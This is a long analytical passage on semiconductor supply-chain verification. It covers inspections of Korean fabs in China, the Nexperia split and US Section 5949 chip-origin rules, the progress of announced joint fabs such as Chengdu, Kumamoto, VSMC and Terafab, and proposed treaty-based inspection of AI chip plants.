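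American critics worry more about what China could gain from having Samsung's plant in Xi'an than about what the plant makes. If relations broke down, Beijing might seize the machines. Local engineers can also take their knowledge to Chinese competitors. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing DRAM technology to CXMT, and an inspector counting machines would never have noticed such a transfer. This is a better argument for limiting upgrades than for ending inspections. Competitors would have less to learn from the plants' staff if the plants stayed at an older process, but removing inspectors would not reduce leaks.

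Beijing objects to the controls themselves. After the 2025 revocation, a spokesperson for the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the American move selfish and said it turned export controls into a tool. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from the foreign ministry, of "long-arm jurisdiction", about the November 2026 rule on AI chips. The complaint has some force when applied to inspections. The United States would hardly let Chinese officials inspect a plant in Arizona under Chinese law, and the 60-day deadline penalizes a company for a decision that only its government can make. But the buyers knew the conditions when they chose American machines, and Beijing can veto any visit. Beijing also has a practical reason to agree to inspections, since the plants employ many people and supply Chinese customers.

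Officials could get better evidence than a visit provides by making each annual licence depend on monthly figures for wafers started, layer counts and purchases of materials, with machine logs available for comparison. That would let them approve an upgrade while capping total output, instead of arguing about what counts as maintenance. Samsung and SK Hynix might accept this in return for a licence lasting several years. They would probably also need Beijing's consent, because China restricts the transfer of important industrial data abroad.

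## Finding which plant made a finished chip: Nexperia and the US procurement ban

A carmaker or a government purchasing office has to start with a finished product and work back to the plants that made its chips, whereas an American inspector in Xi'an knows which plant to visit. A car can contain thousands of chips, most of them cheap and made on old processes. A laboratory could open one, as with SMIC's phone processors, but the work would cost far more than the part, and simple diodes from two plants may look alike. Buyers therefore rely mainly on what their suppliers tell them.

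### The split at Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, ships more than 110 billion diodes, transistors and simple logic chips a year. It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and packages most of its chips in Asia. Before the split, about 70% of shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, for which Yicai Global interviewed the head of the Chinese unit. Techzine's *Crisis at Nexperia* instead gives 70% as the share of chips that start in Europe and go to China for packaging. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the wafers used in Dongguan came from Europe.

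Evertiq's *Nexperia Warns of China chip risks; German auto industry responds* (2025) reports that the Dutch government took temporary control of Nexperia on 30 September 2025 and that China blocked exports of the company's products from 4 October. On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court, suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. Nexperia's Chinese entities then stopped following instructions from headquarters.

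In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), headquarters wrote that it could not guarantee the intellectual property, technology, authenticity or quality of products delivered from the Chinese site on or after 13 October. It had already warned customers not to buy them, as Dutch News' *Nexperia warns customers over chips made in China* (2025) reported. Headquarters explained that it could no longer oversee production, but didn't describe any part that had failed. Because the cutoff marks the loss of oversight rather than a change in the chips, a part delivered on 14 October could well have contained a Hamburg die that Dongguan had packaged in September under the old rules.

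Nexperia's headquarters announced on 29 October that it had suspended wafer shipments to Dongguan because the Chinese side refused to pay for them. The Chinese unit said the shipments stopped on 26 October and called the suspension a unilateral decision, according to Pandaily's *Nexperia China Issues Statement on Wafer Supply Disruption* (2025).

Carmakers worried mostly about getting any parts at all. Honda halted a plant in Mexico in late October. Nexperia said customers in several industries were reporting imminent stoppages even after China had agreed to let exports resume. Its headquarters offered what Nexperia called "workaround solutions" while it expanded its other sites. Some customers reportedly bought European wafers themselves and sent them to China for packaging. This was inconvenient, but they knew which plant had made the wafers and could check how many chips came back.

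### Where Dongguan found its wafers

The Chinese unit said in early November 2025 that it had secured new wafer supplies (Cheng, 2025, *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds*). It later gave Yicai Global a more gradual account, saying it began looking for alternatives in the last quarter of 2025, brought in 300 mm wafers from Chinese manufacturers around the end of March 2026, and reached "risk production" in July and August. In risk production, a plant makes chips for sale before it has fully proved the process.

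Yicai Global doesn't name the manufacturers. One candidate is WingSkySemi, a Shanghai plant linked to Zhang. Three months before the split, Nexperia told a customer in *Product Change Notification CN-202501002F* (2025) that WingSkySemi's 300 mm wafers were entering a second phase of use in one of its processes.

In August 2026 the Chinese unit's chief executive, John Chang, said that nearly 100% of its chip production was now local. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, also reported the company's claim that it had shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months without a quality incident. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reported complete Chinese supply chains for two product groups, logic chips and MOSFETs, a type of power transistor. A month later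 the head of the unit still expected that completing them for all three main product lines would take until the end of the year, so "nearly 100%" probably left something out.

The 40 billion figure is plausible. If Dongguan handled 70% of 110 billion chips a year, it would normally have shipped about 71 billion in eleven months, so 40 billion is a little over half its old rate. But risk production on the new wafers started only in July, so most of the 40 billion must have been made from other wafers. Dongguan may have used up European stock or bought older, smaller wafers from Chinese plants. A chip packaged there in spring 2026 could have started in any of these places.

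The quality claim is harder to assess. Faults in car parts can take years to appear, and the Chinese unit is reporting on itself. Headquarters isn't neutral either, because it now competes with that unit for customers.

The dispute between the two sides had worsened by late 2026. Headquarters had asked for financial data on its Chinese subsidiaries and received no substantive answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). In August a Chinese court froze headquarters' stakes in five of those subsidiaries. In November headquarters sued Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese side for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Wingtech, which had filed its own claim for 8 billion yuan in May, rejected the allegations (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's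 $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) quotes its stock exchange filing).

Headquarters owns the Nexperia trademarks and patents, and on 2 November a court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment in the EU to limit headquarters' enforcement of them. But both sides sell chips under the Nexperia name, so a buyer can no longer tell from the brand which side made a part.

### What Section 5949 bans

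Section 5949 of the US defence act for fiscal 2023 will make this kind of uncertainty a legal problem for companies that sell electronics to the federal government. From 23 December 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. For critical systems, such as those for weapons and intelligence, the ban also covers a product that uses another product containing such a chip. An agency might then have to reject a drone's ground station because of a chip in the drone.

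The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, proposed the details in February 2026 in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). Comments closed on 20 April, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the proposal "overly broad in its practical application".

The ban covers anything "designed, produced, or provided by" the three companies or their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. The Commerce or Defense Secretary can add other companies connected to the Chinese government. The proposal counts even a diode as a semiconductor. It doesn't name Nexperia, but a Nexperia diode would be banned if one of the Dongguan plant's unnamed wafer suppliers was SMIC.

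Agencies can keep and repair equipment they already have. Commercial products with no alternative source get another year, until December 2028, and agency heads can grant renewable waivers of up to two years. Small purchases are not exempt.

### The inquiry expected of contractors

Before bidding, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products and certify the result. If it doesn't already have the information, it must require its direct suppliers to inquire and certify, and those suppliers may have to ask their own. Nobody has to commission an independent audit. A company acting in good faith may rely on a supplier's certificate unless it finds a discrepancy or has another reason to doubt it.

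The FAR Council considered requiring evidence such as a hardware bill of materials, which lists every component in a product, but decided against it because of the likely cost and because the industry doesn't use such lists widely enough. It argues that the penalties for non-compliance will deter false statements. This argument is least convincing for suppliers furthest down the chain. If a chip broker abroad signs a false certificate, every company above it can pass the statement on in good faith, and the broker may be beyond the reach of American courts.

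The rule is better at getting information from contractors that discover a mistake. A contractor that finds or suspects a banned chip after winning a contract must report it within 72 hours and name the plants that fabricated, packaged and tested it, if it knows them. Reporting promptly generally protects the contractor from civil liability, but if it made the product itself, it must also have made a documented effort to find and remove such chips to qualify for that protection.

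The FAR Council estimates that an inquiry will cost a prime contractor $1,118.25 in the first year, for about 12 hours of work, and a supplier $380 per product. It expects the whole rule to cost companies and the government $1.86 billion over ten years. These figures assume that each prime contractor has five suppliers. If a computer maker has 40 chip suppliers, their inquiries for a single product would cost $15,200, compared with $1,900 for five suppliers.

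The estimate of how many companies will find a banned chip also looks low. The FAR Council describes it as 5% of all prime contractors and suppliers making inquiries, but its figure of 2,295 is 5% of the prime contractors alone; 5% of both groups would be 13,770. At the FAR Council's average of $50,000 to replace a product that a company resells or uses, the first-year cost would rise from $115 million to $689 million.

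### Joint ventures and shared packaging lines

The proposal defines a "subsidiary" as a company more than 50% owned by its parent. SMIC South would not qualify, because SMIC held only about 38.5% of it after the 2020 funding round. To be covered, the plant would have to count as an "affiliate", a term the proposal doesn't define. Under the general definition in federal purchasing rules, two businesses are affiliates if one controls or can control the other, or if a third party can control both. SMIC runs SMIC South, so the plant should qualify. Read broadly, the definition could also cover any two companies that the same Chinese state fund can control.

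A company that uses SMIC's technology isn't necessarily an SMIC affiliate. If Hua Hong makes chips on a process licensed from SMIC, Hua Hong is still the producer, and the chips would probably be allowed unless SMIC had designed or supplied them or officials added Hua Hong to the list.

A die made by SMIC remains banned even if a Malaysian company packages it. The proposal is unclear on whether a die from an allowed foundry becomes banned if an SMIC affiliate packages it. It might, because the proposal defines a semiconductor as an "enclosed" device, and the packager encloses the die.

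SJ Semiconductor has handled both kinds of die. SMIC sold its stake in 2021, so SJ Semiconductor's packaging alone shouldn't trigger the ban. The same line could package a GlobalFoundries die and an SMIC die on the same day, but only the GlobalFoundries die would be allowed. An audit of the packaging company's ownership wouldn't show which die a chip contained, so a contractor would need to know which wafer each batch came from.

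### Lot codes and change notices

Plants already keep lot records that link finished chips to the wafers they came from. A wafer plant gives each batch of wafers, often 25, a lot number. The packaging plant gives each batch of chips its own number and records which wafers it used. It prints a short code on the package, if there is room, and a fuller one on the label of the reel that holds the finished parts. A buyer who finds a suspicious part can send the code to the manufacturer, which looks up the packaging batch and then the wafers.

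One production lot of small parts can contain millions of chips. A 200 mm wafer has room for about 250,000 dies that are 0.3 mm on a side, so a 25-wafer lot could fill about 2,000 reels of 3,000 parts each. That makes lot codes very cheap, but it also means that the code leads to the wrong wafers if someone mixes parts from two lots or puts a genuine label on another reel.

The records also have to remain accessible. Nexperia says managers in China ordered their computer systems separated from those at headquarters in late 2025 and had hard disks removed from company laptops. The Chinese unit says headquarters cut off its access. Either way, a customer with a lot code from Dongguan may now have to ask one side about the packaging and the other about the wafer.

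Buyers learn about a new plant from change notices before its parts arrive. The July 2025 notice gave 90 days' warning of the new wafer source and a change in product marking. Nexperia's *Customer Information Notification CN-202605012I* (2026) announced more packaging capacity at ATX-China, a site in Shanghai that is apparently run by a subcontractor. A chip packaged in China was therefore not necessarily packaged in Dongguan.

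The usual process also lets customers test samples before they accept a change. In one notice adding a packaging site to reduce export-control problems, Nexperia offered samples only after mass production had begun, so customers had to accept the site before they could test chips packaged there. This was probably the quickest way to keep them supplied.

### Certificates, audits and markings

A certificate of origin is of little use for Section 5949 because it names only a country, so chips from SMIC and chips from TSMC's Nanjing plant would both be listed as Chinese. Countries also disagree about which manufacturing step determines origin. In April 2025 China's semiconductor industry association told importers to declare the location of the wafer plant, whereas American customs rulings have often gone by the place of assembly. A chip made from a Hamburg die and packaged in Dongguan could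 therefore count as German when imported into China and as Chinese when imported into the United States.

A customer can check the records behind a certificate with an audit. The auditor picks a finished reel, traces its lot number back to the wafers, and compares the records with invoices and delivery notes. The auditor can also check the totals. Suppose a packager says it uses only Hamburg wafers and received 1,000 of them in a month, with 250,000 dies each. If it shipped 400 million chips that month, at least 150 million must have come from other wafers or from stock. Car companies already audit important suppliers, but usually for quality, and visiting every maker of a one-cent part would be impractical.

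Many dies also carry tiny markings in their metal layers, such as the designer's name, a part number or a year. These are difficult to alter after manufacture, and a laboratory can read them by dissolving the package. But the markings come from the masks, so a second plant using the same masks would produce identical ones.

A chip can carry an identifier that distinguishes it from other chips. While testing the wafer, a plant can record each die's lot, wafer and position by burning fuses inside it. Some chips instead derive a number from random differences between their transistors, which even the manufacturer cannot copy. The manufacturer registers the number, and a buyer later reads the chip and looks for a match. This works for processors and memory, but an ordinary diode has no circuit for storing or reporting a number, so the method would miss much of what Nexperia sells.

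| Method | Cost to the buyer | How a false statement could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's certificate | $380 per supplier and product, by the FAR Council's estimate | One supplier lies and the others repeat it |
| Lot code | Very low if the records exist | Someone swaps labels, mixes lots or alters the records |
| Customer audit | Staff time and travel for each plant | The plant keeps a second set of records or hides some deliveries |
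| Die marking | Laboratory work and the loss of the chip | Another plant uses the same masks |
| Unit identifier | Low per reading, after the designer has built it in | The plant registers a genuine chip under a false origin |

The best affordable improvement to Section 5949 would be to check a sample of certificates against lot records. Officials could choose products at random, have the contractors trace selected chips to a wafer lot, and ask the named foundry whether it had shipped that lot to that packager. If 1% of certified products contained a traceable banned chip, checking 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A dishonest supplier would then need false records that matched those of a foundry it didn't control.

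## Announced joint plants and what they came to make

A buyer tracing a diode at least has the diode. When companies announce a joint plant, there is no chip to examine for years, and sometimes there never is one. Governments and shareholders commit money anyway, on the strength of an announcement that usually gives the owners, a process, a number of wafers a month and a date. Any of these can change before the first sale, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. (Hua Hong's reported 7 nm work is the reverse case, a process the company has not announced.)

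### From press release to steady output

A new plant typically takes three to five years to go from a signed agreement to volume production. The stages overlap, and a company may pour concrete before it has raised all the money for the plant.

| Stage | What an outsider can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | The text, if published; the register entry for the new company | Whether anyone has to build |
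| Funding | Paid-in capital, loans, official subsidy decisions | Whether the partners will pay later instalments |
| Permits | Land titles, environmental approvals, power and water connections | Whether the company will use them |
| Construction | Satellite and ground photographs | What will go inside |
| Tool installation | Machine orders, import data, job advertisements for process engineers | Whether the set of machines is complete |
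| First wafers | Usually only the company's own statement | How many wafers, and how good |
| Customer qualification | Change notices, prototypes in customers' laboratories | Whether the customer will order |
| Risk production | Early sales, a few chips with recent date codes | Whether yield holds at higher volume |
| Volume production | Revenue, steady purchases of materials, chips from many months | How full the plant is |

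Construction is the easiest stage to watch and one of the least informative, because the machines usually cost several times as much as the building. A company that loses interest after finishing the shell has spent only a small part of its budget.

Qualification is slow, and outsiders see little of it. A common industry standard for car chips requires the maker to run 77 chips from each of three lots at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, without a failure. If all 231 survive, the customer can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would fail the test. During qualification, a plant can keep its machines and staff busy for months while selling almost nothing.

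### Chengdu: a finished building and no chips

GlobalFoundries, which Abu Dhabi then owned, first tried to build in the Chinese city of Chongqing. It signed a memorandum with the city in 2016, but the project collapsed after the company reported a large loss, according to *GlobalFoundries Abandons Chengdu Wafer Fab* (Geng, 2020). Neighbouring Chengdu then made its own deal with the company.

The partners announced a 300 mm plant in February 2017. They named the joint venture and its main process, the 22 nm 22FDX, but Clarke (2017), in *Globalfoundries to build FDSOI fab in China*, noted that GlobalFoundries disclosed neither the investment nor its share of the venture. The partners planned to start the plant in 2018 with old 180 and 130 nm processes from GlobalFoundries' other plants and add 22FDX in 2019.

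Builders finished the 65,000 m² plant in mid-2018, so anyone following the project by satellite would have judged it roughly on schedule. That October, GlobalFoundries (2018) announced that the partners would skip the first phase and adjust the timetable. It cited market conditions, its own shift towards more specialised processes and "discussions with potential clients". The last reason suggests the company had looked for orders and not found enough.

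| | Promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | GlobalFoundries and the city of Chengdu | The venture closed in 2020 |
| Process | 180/130 nm, then 22 nm | Neither |
| Wafers a month | 20,000 in the first phase, 65,000 in the second | None |
| Date | 2018 and 2019 | Building finished in 2018, production never began |

Chengdu had said total investment could reach $10 billion. In *US semiconductor giant shuts China factory hailed as ‘a miracle’*, Leng describes the closed plant as a $100 million facility, 1% of that sum. Leng also reports that the closure had little to do with the US-China trade war, and that industry experts thought the project was poorly planned from the start.

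About six months before the closure, a GlobalFoundries executive called talk of a sale "just a market rumor" and insisted that the company would not sell the factory. The executive may have been sincere, since Geng reports that GlobalFoundries still held on to the possibility of opening it. But the denial did not address whether the plant would ever make chips. The number of employees would have been a better guide to that. When the company filed its closure notices, it had only 74 employees left to lay off, far too few to run a plant of this size.

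The city then looked for someone else. DIGITIMES reported that the city had approached the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup. TheElec, a Korean trade publication, named a venture between the city and a company run by former Hynix managers as the most likely buyer. Chinese media expected that company to make DRAM there. TheElec's sources disagreed because the designers had laid the building out for foundry work, so the layout of even an empty plant gives some evidence of what its owners can sensibly make in it.

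Hua Hong eventually took over the project. Li (2023) reported in *BYD, Huahong Take On Abandoned Semiconductor Fab Projects in China's Chengdu* that it began building a new plant just west of the original one in December 2023. Photographs of the site from 2024 would have shown a busy chip project at the address in the 2017 announcement, but the owner and the plan had changed.

### Kumamoto: one plant on time, another redesigned

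TSMC and Sony announced a plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, in November 2021. When the car-parts maker Denso joined three months later, the partners added 16 and 12 nm processes to the original 28 and 22 nm and raised the target from 45,000 to 55,000 wafers a month. In February 2024 they opened the building and announced a second plant, and Toyota took a small stake.

| | First plant, promised | First plant, fact | Second plant, promised | Second plant, latest |
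|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | TSMC and Sony | TSMC 86.5%, Sony 6%, Denso 5.5%, Toyota 2% | The same four | The same four |
| Process | 28/22 nm | 28/22 nm, with 16/12 nm added to the plan | 7/6 nm | 3 nm |
| Wafers a month | 45,000 | Target of 55,000; output not published | Over 100,000 for both plants | None yet |
| Date | End of 2024 | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Construction began in 2025, later than planned |

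The first plant was unusual in meeting its schedule. It could do so because it already had a working process, a customer and funding. TSMC, which owned most of the venture, had been running the 28 nm process for a decade. Sony needed logic dies for its image sensors, and the Japanese government had offered up to 476 billion yen.

The partners had planned to start building the second plant by the end of 2024. In June 2025, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, blamed the delay on traffic jams around the site. Press reports pointed to weak demand for car chips and to TSMC's growing commitments in Arizona. Demand for AI chips then changed the plan again, and in February 2026 Wei told Japan's prime minister that the plant would make 3 nm chips. These are far more valuable than the chips the partners had promised, but they are less clearly what Denso and Toyota joined to get, because most car chips use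 older processes.

The first plant still has room to grow. On a July 2026 earnings call, Wei said TSMC would add little capacity for older processes, most of it in Japan and Germany (Liu, 2026, *TSMC limits mature-node expansion and eases pressure on PMIC suppliers*). Outsiders will struggle to measure that growth because TSMC also makes 28 nm chips elsewhere and the partners don't publish how many wafers the plant ships.

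### Singapore: fewer wafers and a new product

The Singapore plant built by the Taiwanese foundry Vanguard and the Dutch chipmaker NXP is the easiest of the four to follow, because both owners are listed companies and announced each step. In June 2024, NXP (2024) set out the plan for their joint venture, VSMC. Vanguard would put in $2.4 billion for 60% and run the plant, while NXP would put in $1.6 billion for 40%. The two would add $1.9 billion for long-term capacity, and outsiders would supply the remaining $1.9 billion or so of the $7.8 billion cost. Each owner would get guaranteed capacity in proportion to its stake.

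By September the partners had their approvals and had signed a technology licence with TSMC, as NXP's *VSMC to begin construction of 300mm fab in second half of 2024* (2024) shows. They broke ground in December, still aiming for 55,000 wafers a month in 2029 (NXP, 2024). The Singapore plant therefore had a tested process under contract before construction began.

| | Promised in June 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
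|---|---|---|
| Owners | Vanguard 60%, NXP 40% | The same |
| Process | 130 to 40 nm, for analogue, power and mixed-signal chips | 130 to 40 nm, with silicon interposers added |
| Wafers a month | 55,000 in 2029 | About 44,000 by 2029 |
| Date | First production in 2027 | Risk production in September 2026; volume production due in the first quarter of 2027 |

The target fell because Vanguard added interposers, which AI processors need to connect their dies to their memory. TrendForce's *TSMC Affiliate VIS Reportedly Weighs Second 12-Inch Fab Amid Tight Capacity* (2026), which relies on Taiwanese press reports, attributes the change to strong demand for advanced packaging. If the owners still divide capacity by stake, NXP's share drops from 22,000 wafers a month to 17,600. A carmaker that had counted on this plant for power chips would get fewer than it expected, without anyone having broken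 a promise to it.

The cost also fell 14%, from $7.8 billion to $6.7 billion, because TSMC helped with equipment. Capacity fell by more, 20%, so each wafer of monthly capacity now costs about $152,000 instead of $142,000. News reports of the opening gave different totals. *VSMC opens US$7.8 billion chip fab in Singapore* (Oh, 2026) kept the original figure, while CNA's *Semiconductor firm VSMC opens first S$8.5 billion plant in Singapore* (2026) gave S$8.5 billion, which is $6.7 billion at about S$1.27 to the dollar. The lower figure is probably current.

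Vanguard had moved more than 200 machines into the building by May 2026 and was using them for trial production. The plant's owner said at the opening on 28 September that the plant had entered risk production, according to Focus Taiwan's *VIS-NXP JV chip fab enters initial production stage* (2026). Evertiq's *VSMC opens its first 12-inch fab in Tampines, Singapore* (2026) reports that construction took 22 months and that the first sample lot had a yield above 99%.

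That yield is less impressive than it sounds. With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, 99% of 10 mm² dies would work, but only about 45% of 800 mm² dies, which are roughly the size of the largest AI processor dies. The plant makes simple chips on old processes, and a sample lot is usually a few dozen wafers at most. The result suggests that the transfer from TSMC worked, but it is little evidence that the plant can do the same with 44,000 wafers a month.

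The evidence for demand is stronger. Chen (2026), in *VSMC Singapore fab fully booked as VIS weighs Fab 2*, reports that customers have taken all the capacity and that the partners are beginning to evaluate a second plant. TrendForce says customers are also covering the remaining funding gap with prepayments under long-term contracts. This matters because "fully booked" can mean very little if customers can cancel. The prepayment agreements also go further than the discussions GlobalFoundries had with potential clients in Chengdu.

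### Terafab: foundations in Texas

Terafab is the largest of the four projects and the least advanced. SpaceX and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk, said in August 2026 that they would build it in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. Musk said it will be the largest building on Earth (Stimson, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant*). The plant would make AI chips for Tesla's robots and driverless taxis and for data centres in space.

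SpaceX and Tesla have confirmed the site, an initial investment of $16.8 billion, more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and at least 3,000 jobs (Evertiq, *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant*, 2026). Yu (2026), in *Inside Terafab*, counts the AI developer xAI as a third user, but SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, so it isn't a separate partner. Intel said in April that it was joining the project, but it has not made clear whether it will license a process, help run the plant or make some of the chips in its own plants.

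| | Promised | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | SpaceX and Tesla | The same, with Intel in an undefined role |
| Process | 2 nm, according to Musk | No sign of installed machines |
| Wafers a month | At least 100,000 to begin with, according to Musk | None |
| Date | Test chips in 2027, production timeline pointing to 2028 | Foundations |

The dates come from *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026), an article on a local website in Charlotte, North Carolina, and deserve caution until the companies put them in a filing. The same article reports that the project might eventually cost $119 billion. The money confirmed so far is about 14% of that.

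Photographs from late September show that workers had poured concrete foundations and prepared reinforcing steel for the next sections, and that the cleared area was still growing (Jin, 2026, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*). In October, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still called Terafab a "proposed facility". The foundations show that the companies are spending money, but they could equally well carry a chip plant, a research laboratory or a warehouse.

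A hundred million square feet is about 9.3 million m², so $16.8 billion comes to roughly $1,800 per square metre. The empty Chengdu plant, which had no production, cost about $1,500 per square metre on Leng's figure. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* also puts the full floor area and the initial investment side by side in its headline, but that money can't build and equip the full area. It must be for a first part, and the companies would have to state the size of that part before anyone could judge the plan.

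The schedule is also hard to believe for this building. The Singapore plant took 22 months from groundbreaking to its first sample lot, using a licensed process that engineers had used for years. At the same speed, a plant begun in August 2026 would run its first wafers in June 2028. The companies could make test chips in 2027 on a small research line or in one of Intel's plants, but those chips would not be evidence about the Grimes County plant.

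None of this means that Musk is misleading anyone. He needs chips and has more money than GlobalFoundries had in 2017. But neither SpaceX nor Tesla has ever run a leading-edge process, so the first thing to look for is a technology agreement like the one TSMC signed for Singapore. Large orders at ASML would come next, and ASML sells so few of its most advanced machines that a buyer on this scale would be noticed.

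### How governments check what they paid for

A government that subsidises a plant can demand evidence that a newspaper or a rival cannot. The simplest way to get it is to pay in instalments. Under the American CHIPS Act of 2022, the Commerce Department releases most grants as the company reaches agreed milestones in construction, tool installation and production. The law requires target dates in every major award and lets the department recover some or all of the money if the company misses them. The department can also recover the full amount if the company knowingly takes part in certain joint research with organisations such as listed Chinese firms, or expands too much in China within ten years. Award terms generally give officials access to the company's records and sites.

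These rights are effective only if the government is willing to use them. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. Intel disclosed that the new agreement removed earlier project milestones and that the company had received $5.7 billion sooner than planned. The government now owns a valuable stake, but it can no longer withhold those payments if Intel's plants in Ohio or Arizona fall further behind.

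Tax credits involve fewer checks of this kind. The American credit for chip plants, as amended by Congress in 2025, covers 35% of qualifying investment if construction begins by the end of 2026. If all of Terafab's initial $16.8 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $5.9 billion. The deadline gives any builder a good reason to start construction before then, even if its manufacturing process is not ready. A company can claim the credit only when the building and machines go into service, but it does not have to promise the tax authorities a number of wafers.

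Japan approves a specific production plan. For Kumamoto, the company must keep producing for at least ten years, increase output when chips are scarce and protect its technology, or it may have to repay the subsidy. This approach proved difficult to apply to the second plant. Officials offered up to 732 billion yen for a plan based on 6 and 7 nm chips. When TSMC moved to 3 nm, they had to decide whether a better process with a later start broke the plan or improved it. Few governments would refuse the better process, but the purpose of the subsidy has also changed, from securing chips for Japanese carmakers towards supplying AI.

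In the European Union, national governments subsidize chip plants with the European Commission's approval. Germany has permission to give €5 billion to a Dresden plant in which TSMC holds 70% and Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10% each. The conditions include taking priority orders in a shortage and sharing profits above forecast with the German state. European officials often call this profit-sharing "clawback", but in the United States the term refers to a penalty for delay or a forbidden partnership.

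The European Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that the targets and monitoring of the EU's Chips Act lacked clarity. The Commission controls only about 5% of the €86 billion that the Act is supposed to mobilise by 2030, so it has little power over what the rest buys. The auditors also warned that because the money goes to a few large projects, one cancellation could affect the whole sector. Three months later Intel cancelled its plant in Magdeburg, for which Germany had set aside nearly €10 billion. Germany had not yet paid out the money because it had tied payment to construction.

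Wisconsin's contract with Foxconn for a display factory shows how a subsidy can be tied to the kind of plant a company builds. In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer promised the state a $10 billion plant for large screens and 13,000 jobs, in return for up to $2.85 billion in state tax credits. State auditors found the next year that Wisconsin's procedures could have let Foxconn collect credits for employees who did not work in the state. But Foxconn missed its first hiring target and received no credits, and in 2020 officials refused another claim because the company had not built the plant described in the contract. A new agreement in 2021 reduced the promise to 1,454 jobs and the credits to $80 million. Wisconsin could refuse the 2020 claim because the contract specified the size of glass the factory would process. A chip subsidy contract can likewise specify the manufacturing process, the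 number of wafers per month and how many months the plant must sustain that output.

### What shareholders can see

Investors have no right to visit a plant, but listed companies must publish truthful accounts. GlobalFoundries had no public shareholders in 2017, so it could leave its investment in Chengdu out of the announcement. Vanguard is listed and had to disclose more. SemiMedia, an electronics news site, reported that Vanguard planned NT$60–70 billion of capital spending for 2025, with over 90% going to Singapore. That is close to $2 billion in one year, far more than an empty building would need.

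Readers still have to look at the accounts themselves. The SemiMedia article gives the Singapore plant a utilisation rate of 65% for the last quarter of 2024, when builders had only just broken ground. The figure must be for Vanguard's older plants.

Accounting rules also help to date the start of production. While a company is building a plant, it records the cost as construction in progress. Once the machines are ready for use, the company must start depreciating them, and profits fall until sales catch up. If $5 billion of the Singapore plant's cost is equipment with a five-year life, depreciation is $1 billion a year, even if the machines stand idle. Analysts expect early volume production to dilute Vanguard's profit margin in 2027, according to SETN's *稅後EPS達1.62元！但碰消費疲軟加上AI雜音浮現 「它」目標價遭下修* (2026). If the margin fell while wafer sales rose, that would be good evidence that the plant is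 producing on schedule. If the margin fell and sales did not rise, the plant would be open but mostly idle.

Securities law is less useful for testing the original promise. American rules protect companies from most lawsuits over forecasts, such as "We expect 55,000 wafers a month in 2029," as long as they label them as forecasts and warn of the risks. But a company that falsely states as fact, "We have begun volume production," can face action from both regulators and shareholders. Tesla will have to be careful about that distinction as Terafab proceeds, though so far its statements about the plant's output have all been about the future.

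## Proposals to inspect chip plants under an international agreement

A government that subsidises a plant can require inspections in return. Rival governments have no such leverage over each other's plants, so if they agreed to limit or track AI chips, they would need a treaty that let inspectors in. Several groups of researchers have drafted parts of such a treaty. Most of them fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They focus on chips because training a leading AI model takes thousands of them and few plants can make them. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

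### What the proposals would require of a plant

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes an early proposal in which inspectors would visit plants to find out how many chips they make and whether production follows the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a more detailed proposal. Companies would register their plants with a central body. Inspectors would then check that each plant has the capacity it claims, builds any agreed security features into its chips, and makes or ships nothing unauthorised. They would use cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees.

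Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of plant inspections as "High" and think governments could set them up in under a year. The rating means only that they know of no major technical obstacle. They assume political will like that in the United States after the 9/11 attacks, and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They rate the feasibility of tracking raw materials and parts as "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to three years to set up, but doubt that the materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. They leave the details of production tracking to future work.

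Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest legal text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. Their draft would put the United States and China in charge. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, through packaging and assembly, until the chips reached a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the two governments could cap total production. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the exact definition of an AI chip plant to an annex that has not yet been written.

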